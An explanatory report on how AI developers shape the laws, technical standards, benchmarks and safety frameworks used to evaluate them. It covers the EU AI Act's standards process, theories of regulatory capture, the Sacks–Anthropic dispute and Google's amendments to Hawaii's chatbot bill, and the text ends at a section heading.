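# AI developers and AI systems shaping the rules used to evaluate them

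## Who writes the rules by which AI is judged?

Governments, customers and researchers judge AI systems by four kinds of written rules: laws, technical standards, benchmarks and safety frameworks. Developers, the companies that build and release AI models, influence all four. How much influence they have depends on the kind of rule and how far along it is in development.

A law binds everyone within its scope. Legislators adopt it, though officials often write the first draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, negotiated the final text, which entered into force in August 2024. The same two bodies must approve most changes to it. In July 2026, they made many changes through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

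A technical standard sets out how to build, test or manage a product, and the members of a standards body agree on its text. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes these bodies as private associations. Their experts come from companies, research institutes and public establishments, or work on their own behalf. Anyone can apply to join through a national body, and the expert's institution pays the membership fee.

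A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which people use to compare AI models. University groups, non-profit organisations and developers all publish benchmarks. They don't need approval from any authority, and they can revise or withdraw their benchmarks as they like.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. The developer writes it and can change it, although public authorities have begun to prescribe some of its contents. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has enforced duties on the most advanced models, covering risks such as loss of human control, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A voluntary EU code of practice helps companies meet those duties. Developers that follow it must describe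 in their frameworks who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

### From a legal aim to a technical standard

The AI Act classes recruitment tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, as high-risk. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, therefore requires their providers to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". A provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and is often, but not always, the developer of the underlying model. Robustness means that the system keeps working when its inputs contain errors or its surroundings change.

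The article gives no number for the appropriate level. The Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, ties that level to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the standard changes as the industry's capabilities change. The duty applies to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

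Legislators left the method of evaluation to standards bodies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, including accuracy and robustness. A joint committee of the two bodies is drafting the standards. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry lists the accuracy standard as prEN 18229-4, where "pr" marks a draft. The entry of the same name from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of DIN's project on the standard.

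The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, warned in a 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expected them to set criteria for providers to choose their own, and to specify the evidence that providers must keep to justify the choice. A single threshold would be hard to set because an error rate that is tolerable in software for sorting applications could be disastrous in a medical device, and no committee can foresee every use.

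The committee's experts write the standard and can revise it. European Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission said that it checks whether a standard follows the law and the original request. It can refuse to endorse a finished text, but it cannot interfere in the technical content of one that passes those checks.

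### How a voluntary document gains legal force

A company may ignore a European standard and prove compliance in some other way. A European standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard, and it gains legal weight when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, every system that conforms to a cited standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which is the legal assumption that it meets the requirements covered by that standard, and only those. In practice, this shifts the burden of proof. An authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity, whereas a company that took its own route has to demonstrate it.

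EN 18286, a standard that has already been through this process, covers quality management, the procedures by which a company controls its own work. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy-tracking service, the private associations CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect three months later, on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal. Authorities in 27 countries have to take it into account.

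Gornet and Maxwell argue that harmonised standards are voluntary mainly in theory, since proving compliance another way takes more time and money. They cite two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice: *Fra.bo* (2012), which showed that a standard can be mandatory in effect, and *James Elliott* (2016), which held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

Public bodies keep some control after a standard is cited. The European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. *Article 41* of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if no citation is expected and the standards bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or neglected fundamental rights. These specifications carry the same presumption, and a company that departs from them must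 show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that officials told EU lawmakers they had no plan to do so at the time. Legislators instead used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Its preamble cites the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The JRC attributed the slow drafting to the difficulty of reaching consensus. Although nothing in its account suggests that companies stalled on purpose, late standards ease the pressure on them much as lenient ones would.

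A legislature can also name a document directly in the statute, either requiring companies to follow it or giving those that do a legal defence. Legislators keep control of the content if the statute names a dated edition, but if it names the document "as amended", whoever revises the document also changes the law.

### From the standard to a test result

Article 15 obliges the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so for now providers must decide how to measure accuracy themselves. They can draw on existing documents such as ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification that the guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* describes as a broad overview of statistical metrics for classification problems.

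The choice of metric can decide the outcome. Imagine 1,000 job applicants, of whom 50 are suitable, and two ranking systems:

- System A rejects everybody. It makes 50 mistakes, so its accuracy (the share of correct decisions) is 950/1,000, or 95%.
- System B finds 40 of the 50 suitable people and wrongly puts forward 60 others. It makes 10 + 60 = 70 mistakes, so its accuracy is 93%.

System A scores higher than system B on accuracy, even though A is useless. Its recall, the share of suitable applicants it finds, is 0%, compared with 80% for B. Both metrics are legitimate, and a provider could report only accuracy without saying anything false. Article 15 gives buyers some protection by requiring the provider to declare in the instructions for use which metrics it used and what levels the system reached.

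For a recruitment tool, the provider generally decides whether 93% is good enough. *Article 43*, in the Commission's edition, prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under that procedure, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation.

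The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. Providers in this area need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI inside regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new act of Parliament, taking into account how well internal control has prevented harm and whether enough assessors exist.

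Gornet and Maxwell describe the chain of control, from drafting to auditing, as private, with the EU institutions only approving and supervising. That is about right for the period before a product goes on sale. Afterwards, public authorities can investigate and impose fines. The responsible authority is usually a national one, or the AI Office if the same corporate group built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

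Some American lawmakers have proposed a different split for the most powerful models. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, June 2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives that would require large developers to be audited twice a year by state-licensed private organisations. The draft would also give a legal basis and $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body to which developers voluntarily submit models for testing. Neither the auditors nor the centre could veto a release.

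### Why developers take part, and why critics object

Developers have knowledge that rule-writers need. The JRC observed that many AI techniques move from laboratory to product very quickly, and that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, including generative ones. A committee without people who build such systems would have to guess which tests are feasible. Their skill is scarce enough that StandICT.eu has an open call, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, for specialists to join the drafting.

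Developers also control the models, and outsiders can rarely test an unreleased one without the company's cooperation. They have the money and staff for years of meetings. Because they have to follow the resulting rules, they also have a reason to catch an unworkable clause before it becomes a requirement. Article 40 gives commercial concerns a recognised place in the process by directing participants to promote investment and innovation as well as a balanced representation of interests.

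The difficulty is that the same company profits when a rule is easy for its own product to satisfy. This conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it. An engineer may sincerely propose the metric she knows best, which is quite likely to be one on which her employer's system does well. Nor does the pull always run towards leniency, since a large company can gain from an expensive requirement that smaller rivals cannot afford. (Regulatory capture, the turning of rules away from the public interest and towards the industry's, is the extreme case.)

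Gornet and Maxwell warn that industry can steer standards bodies towards its preferences. They rely on research from 2004 and 2006 about such bodies in general, which gives reason for concern but does not measure industry's influence on AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, went further in the complaint that prompted the European Ombudsman's inquiry, calling AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies do not draft the standards alone, however. The consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according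 to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

### Three ways of shaping a rule

Drafting is the most visible way to shape the rules. A committee member who replaces "report the error rate for each group of applicants" with "report appropriate metrics" changes what every provider must disclose, and anyone who can compare the two drafts will notice.

Funders can shape a rule without writing any of it. Their money determines which experts can afford to attend meetings, which benchmarks get built and which questions get studied. Public funding can offset some of this influence. The European Commission says StandICT.eu's fellowships have channelled more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts.

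Developers' influence is harder to see when they control the information a rule depends on, because the rule's author may be entirely independent. Legislators who tie a duty to the "state of the art" need to know what that is, and developers hold much of the evidence. An assessor who works from the provider's technical documentation has the same problem. If the provider ran six tests and wrote up four, the assessor can apply the rule faithfully and still reach the wrong answer.

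AI models have added another way for developers to influence the rules. An official may use a model to draft a clause, and a researcher may use one to generate test questions. Many evaluations now rely on a model judge, an AI model that scores its own output or another model's. No employee of the developer takes part, yet the developer's training choices affect which wording the model proposes and which answers it scores highly. A list of committee members and funders would not reveal that influence.

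## When does industry influence become capture?

A developer that drafts a clause, pays for a benchmark or supplies test data influences a rule, and may well improve it. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry by that industry's own "intent and action".

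Under this definition, a company's lobbying is not capture if it fails, or if it persuades a regulator to drop a clause that would have hurt the public. A single favourable ruling is not capture either, because the definition requires a pattern. That pattern may appear in the law itself or in how officials apply it, so companies can capture a legislature as well as an agency.

### Why companies may welcome regulation

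George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Control over who may enter the market is often worth more to an industry than money from the state, because new rivals would claim a share of the money. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new trunk carrier into the market since the board's creation in 1938.

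Voters tolerate such arrangements because each of them loses so little. Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost $5 billion or more a year. That was about $25 per person at the time, too little to make most people study oil policy, while refiners had every reason to study it.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because lorries were taking their short-haul freight. Across 48 states, he found higher limits where farmers owned more lorries, where the average rail journey was longer (so lorries competed less with trains), and where more of the roads had a good surface. This pattern is consistent with interest groups competing to influence the limits, but the road-surface result could also reflect governments regulating in the public interest, since better roads can bear heavier loads.

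Stigler later wrote that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. Carpenter and Moss reject this inference, citing the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find them.

### Information, outlook and free labour

Officials who regulate AI need facts that companies hold. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, unequal knowledge and concentrated resources all make an industry more prone to capture, and that AI has all three. A company can also submit more technical material than an agency has time to read, a tactic that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture.

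*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture in the sources cited by 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources. The study therefore found little evidence that public comments alone are a means of information capture. But companies can influence regulators in other ways, such as through private meetings and their control over test results.

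Capture can also work through a shared outlook, which scholars call cultural capture. An official who deals with the same companies for years may start to think as they do without noticing. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss note that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, proves only what Olney expected. They count a shared outlook as capture only if companies deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit and the public lost as a result.

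Much lobbying does not change anyone's views. Political scientists had long noticed that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists give their allies free labour, in the form of policy analysis, political intelligence and help with legislative work.

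"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the limits on legislators' time and staff. A legislator who wants to influence a bill has to draft amendments, negotiate and build a coalition, while also working on other issues. Suppose a senator already wants a law on AI testing, but her only technology adviser has time for either that or a bill on rural broadband. If a developer's lawyers supply a briefing and some draft amendments, she can pursue both. Her opinions and goals are the same, but the developer has increased the effort put into the bill it favours. In economists' terms, lobbying has relaxed her budget constraint without changing her preferences.

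The theory also explains why legislators make time for think tanks that have no campaign money to offer. It doesn't require bribes or lies, but a legislator whose allies can afford lawyers will still get more done than an equally committed colleague whose allies can't. Whether that is capture depends on how the resulting law affects the public.

### Rules that are too weak, and rules that only large companies can afford

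Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that protect established companies from newcomers. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and contrast it with corrosive capture, in which companies persuade officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. They think much of the alarm in recent decades has been about corrosive capture.

The entry-barrier kind of capture works through fixed costs. If a compulsory safety audit cost $5 million regardless of company size, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half. Such a burden doesn't prove capture, because a rule can be worth having and still favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the proof of safety and effectiveness that American regulators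 require for new drugs, and the banking rules of 2010, whose costs drove out many smaller banks.

The remedies differ too, because repealing an entry barrier may help the public, but repealing a rule that companies have already weakened would give them the rest of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off than with no rule, from strong capture, where it would do better with no rule or a completely new one. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and it usually calls for repairing the rule rather than repealing it.

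Opinions differ on whether capture in AI is likelier to weaken regulation or to produce rules that keep competitors out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), and most feared weak regulation or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly for fear of capture, but is sceptical of that motive because technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

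### The dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's "AI czar", made the entry-barrier accusation against Anthropic, writing on X that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the remark, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

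A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that the company had long preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had supported California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that damaging start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

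The exemption is good evidence against the claim about start-ups, at least for this law. It is less informative about competition among the companies above the threshold, where a disclosure rule is least burdensome for whichever company already discloses most.

The accuser's interests also matter. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups have a stake in light regulation. Accusations of capture often come from people who dislike the outcome. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and found that those who had lost the policy dispute were more likely to call the process captured. This doesn't make such accusations false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence.

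The argument continued in September 2026, when Sacks, by then Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He wanted to keep developers in check through product liability, without an approval regime.

Commentators on the right and left also objected to the companies' role. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thought "capture" was the wrong word because big business had created the rules in the first place. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supported regulation but did not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic circulated a federal bill in October, Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*,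 quoted the narrow conditions under which the government could block a model and dismissed the bill as "a bad joke". Within a year, critics had complained both that Anthropic wanted too much regulation and that it was offering too little.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to dispute.
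2. How policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest.
3. What the industry deliberately did to bring this about, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A company's motive isn't enough to prove capture, and neither is its benefit from a rule, since it can gain by luck, through an official's mistake or as a side effect of good policy. The authors accept that their test will miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are the more common error. The case they consider closest to full proof is the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, and even there they find the evidence of industry's intent and action incomplete.

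The public interest is hard to define in a field as new as AI. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This approach works reasonably well for technical standards. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, so a critic can ask whether a standard ensures that level. The approach works badly when the statute itself is suspected of capture, because companies may have helped write the law being used as the benchmark.

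Proving Sacks's charge would take a lot of work, none of which appears in his post. An investigator would have to estimate what the public gains from published safety protocols and what they cost smaller competitors, then show that California's law struck the wrong balance in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic's support for the law is on record, which covers part of the third requirement, but the investigator would still need evidence that the company meant to disadvantage rivals and that its support changed the outcome.

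### What the interviews show

Wei and colleagues use a looser definition than Carpenter and Moss. They require a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, and they don't require intent. In January and February 2024 they interviewed people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews named these channels of influence, among others:

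| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering attention towards or away from particular problems, metrics or policies | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and other ties | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Drawing on officials' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
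| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, speaking invitations or other favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting rule-making | 1 |
| Information overload | Submitting more than officials can assess | 1 |

Interviews can uncover things that leave no public record, such as what a lobbyist said over dinner. They also help explain how a channel of influence works. One interviewee described companies steering debate into technical detail, where they have better data and civil society groups struggle to take part.

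The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels before asking which mattered, which may have raised some of the counts. Still, the experts were selective, since two of the listed channels got only one mention each.

The study mainly addresses the third requirement of Carpenter and Moss's test, and only the part about what companies do. On the first requirement, the interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation, with broad agreement only on preventing harm. On the second, most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured, although many worried about the amount of industry influence.

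Some of their reasoning is also out of date. One expert doubted that developers were seeking barriers to competition, since they had not yet made AI a commercial success. By October 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, according to Amodei.

### What the news articles show

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in regulated companies), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and coded 249 instances.

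The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that its own experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters reports, and the "revolving door" between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. Such large gaps suggest that the frequencies depend heavily on who picked the articles.

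The results also depend on who codes the articles. Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which doesn't show that another team would reach the same list.

Several of the mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that breaks a copyright law or exaggerates what its product can do may be harming the public, but it hasn't necessarily influenced any rule. The study by Birhane and colleagues is more useful as a record of arguments against regulation, which they found in 49 of the articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15).

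News reports can establish that a minister joined a company or that an executive made a threat. They rarely show whether a rule would have been different otherwise, and they leave out anything reporters never heard about. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, so their data don't fully support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

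To show that industry influence changed a rule, a researcher would need to compare successive drafts, find out who asked for each change, and show that officials would not have made it anyway. Scholars of American rule-making have attempted parts of this, and Tran and colleagues review the results. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while computational studies of very large sets of comments find weak associations at best between what commenters request and what the rules contain. Love analyzed 854 federal rules and found that when agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court, so a final rule may quote a company at length even if the company had no effect on it.

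## What changes when developers draft AI laws?

Outside groups, including companies, charities and campaigners, often write bills for legislators to introduce as their own. These are called model bills. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million bills with known models. They found that more than 10,000 bills introduced over eight years copied a model almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of those became law.

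In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied which lawmakers use model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes pro-business laws in the states. Legislators were most likely to rely on these bills when they lacked the time and staff to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists give their allies free labour.

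Matching text can show where a law's wording came from, but not whether the law would otherwise have been different. States also copy one another, and a company that operates in all fifty states has a legitimate reason to want the same rule in each. Two cases from 2026 provide more evidence. In public testimony, Google edited at least one of a group of similar state bills on chatbots. Anthropic wrote an entire federal bill on the most powerful models, and the text leaked.

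### Six bills that resembled Oregon's

Colorado took up its chatbot bill amid concern about the technology's role in several suicides by young people, as Murray reported in *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. Oregon had passed a chatbot law, SB 1546, in March 2026. That month Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the Oregon law with bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, and found them strikingly similar in structure. Under a typical measure, a chatbot must regularly make clear that it isn't human, and the company must prevent replies that prompt suicidal thoughts and tell the state when it refers users to mental health services. Minors get extra protection, such as a ban on sexual content.

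The six bills differed from Oregon's law in three ways. One was an exemption, in every bill except Georgia's, for chatbots housed within another service. If a 14-year-old talked to an assistant inside a social media app, the company could claim the exemption because the app is not mainly a chatbot, even if the same assistant would have to follow every rule on its own website. Transformer noted that the clause could exempt popular Meta and Google chatbots.

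The bills also limited who could sue. The most restrictive of the six left enforcement to the state attorney general alone. A private right of action lets people who have been harmed sue a company themselves. Oregon, California and Washington all provide one, according to Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for AI accountability. (The Hawaii legislature published his testimony in the same file as the state Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026).)

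The third difference was the test for treating a user as a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" about the user's age. Arizona's applied its rules for minors only to account holders, so they would not cover a child who used a chatbot without registering.

Transformer inferred from the bills' shared exemptions that someone had coordinated them "in some form". Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, but neither the company nor the sponsors answered questions about Google's role. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said that technology lobbyists routinely supply full bills and amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" as it worked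 through individual provisions with lawmakers. Such consistency would also produce similar bills without a common template.

### The arguments about the three clauses

Google explained its position on built-in chatbots in testimony to the Hawaii Senate in February. It pointed out that Google Maps uses generative AI to suggest places to visit, and that its chatbot, Gemini, can summarise a long document in Google Docs. Rules about emotional dependence would make little sense for these uses. The legislature published Google's testimony with Tolentino's *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), which came from the state's consumer protection office.

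The examples are fair, but they support a narrower exemption than the one in the bills. The Colorado Senate's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* contained such an exemption. It covered "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program", but not products designed for emotional companionship or features of social media platforms. An early House version of Hawaii's bill used the same wording without those two limits. A map that suggests restaurants could qualify under either text, but a virtual friend inside a social media app could qualify only under Hawaii's.

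According to Transformer, businesses have long argued that private lawsuits encourage excessive or frivolous litigation. Advocates replied that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce the law alone. Jaisimha, a former Amazon and Microsoft executive, told Hawaii legislators that the risk of being sued is a major factor in whether a company pays for a safety change. He added that the industry had stayed neutral on private lawsuits in California, Washington and Oregon. If he is right, companies may dislike laws that allow private lawsuits but can tolerate them.

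The argument about age is harder to settle. The Young People's Alliance, a student group, wanted companies to protect anyone they "should reasonably know" to be a minor. Otherwise, it said, a company could ignore obvious signs of a user's age and claim not to know it. Bagchi feared that even the existing wording could push companies to verify ages or collect more data about behaviour, and he saw no way to verify that a user was a minor without invading privacy.

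Jaisimha proposed a definition that partly met both concerns, but the legislature did not adopt it. Under this definition, a company would "know" whatever it had already learned or inferred about a user's age for any purpose, including advertising, but would not have to collect anything new. A business that sold advertisements aimed at teenagers could not then claim that it didn't know which users were teenagers.

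### How Google edited Hawaii's bill

Hawaii's SB 3001 is the best documented of the six because the legislature published the testimony, a committee's list of changes and the final text. Google supported the bill at a Senate hearing on 10 February and proposed eight sets of amendments. The bill then covered guests without accounts and chatbots integrated into other products, and Google asked the senators to exclude both. Whoever wrote the original bill, it differed from what Google wanted on two of the points that later drew the most criticism.

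Few people outside government took part at that stage. The Hawaii State Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026) names Google and two state departments as supporters, and Aidgentic, a small automation company, as the only opponent. The attorney general and the consumer protection office sent comments. No child-safety or consumer group appears on the list.

Two Senate committees then made 13 amendments. Several correspond to requests from Google, and several to requests from state agencies. The table tracks five of Google's requests from February to the final Act.

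| Google's request | What the Senate committees did | What the final Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Remind users every three hours, not hourly | Agreed | Hourly reminders for known minors, unless a disclaimer stays on screen |
| Cover only people with accounts | Revised the definition of "account holder" | Defines a user as someone with an account or profile |
| Leave out chatbots built into other services | Revised the definition of the services covered | Has no general exemption, but covers only "AI companions" |
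| Delete a clause that Google read as allowing private lawsuits | Made violations an unfair or deceptive practice, as the consumer office had asked | Keeps the committees' change but creates no private right of action |
| Allow a year before the rules apply | Set a start date of 1 July 2027 | Took effect on approval |

Some of these changes might have happened without Google. California and New York already used three-hour reminders, as Google's testimony noted, and the committees said they wanted parity with other states. The attorney general prompted one of the larger cuts. The original bill would have stopped chatbots from making statements to minors that simulated emotional dependence or romantic innuendo. The attorney general warned that this provision could violate the constitutional right to free speech and recommended deleting it, and the committees removed restrictions on statements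 that might make a chatbot seem human.

By April, campaigners had noticed the bill. Mick Tobin, a co-founder of the Young People's Alliance, told a House committee that "Big Tech lobbyists" had probably written it, since identical text was appearing in other states. His testimony linked to Transformer's article, so it isn't independent evidence. Advocates were supplying legislative language too. Tobin said his group had persuaded another House committee to add limits on manipulative design and remove exemptions, using text from a rival Hawaii bill and a new Washington law.

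Google then asked the House to restore the exemptions and delete the subsection containing the new limits. It also proposed a replacement clause on parental controls, under which companies would provide tools "to manage the account holder's screen time and account settings". This clause left the clearest trace of Google's wording in the law. The final text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires tools "to manage the user's screen time and account settings".

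The final Act omits the House's ban on techniques meant to foster emotional dependency. It does prohibit rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, as well as outputs that discourage them from leaving.

The list of seven exemptions did not return either, but the legislature narrowed the Act in another way. A system counts as an AI companion only if it is designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering past conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Google had testified that it designed Gemini to help prevent the simulation of human-like relationships. Google could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply to Gemini, which would be a better result for the company than most of the edits it requested.

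Trade groups had also pressed for a narrower scope. CTIA, which represents wireless companies, wanted the bill to focus on systems that simulate companionship or emotion and to exempt customer-service chatbots. The record doesn't show whose request led to the final definition.

Another clause of the Act protects the developer of an underlying model when a different company uses it to build a companion that breaks the rules. The company that develops the companion and offers it to the public is responsible. Aidgentic had asked for nearly the reverse, arguing in February that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should be liable because small companies can't fix flaws in models they don't control. Google's published requests did not include the clause, but large developers benefit from it.

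Enforcement will depend on the state, but the Act does not include the $450,000 that the consumer protection office requested to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. The office had more success with the prohibition on passing a chatbot off as a mental health professional. An earlier draft applied it only to companies that acted "knowingly or intentionally". The office objected that intent would be hard to prove, and the final text dropped the phrase.

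Google was also more willing to accept regulation than some industry trade groups. NetChoice opposed the bill in March, although its *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition* (Bos, 2026) praised the bill's disclosure rules and crisis protocols. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it in April and wanted the rules for minors to cover only children under 13. The Act would probably have been weaker, or might not have passed, if legislators had taken their text from either group.

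Google's support committed it to relatively few changes. It told the Senate that Gemini already had safeguards for minors against sexual content and simulated relationships, and that a law would set a "responsibility floor" for everyone else. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* asks Congress for similar rules, including disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a ban on gamified rewards. A former congressional staffer described this strategy to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company favours a law that copies its existing practice. The public may still benefit if other companies lack those safeguards.

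### Five of the six bills became law

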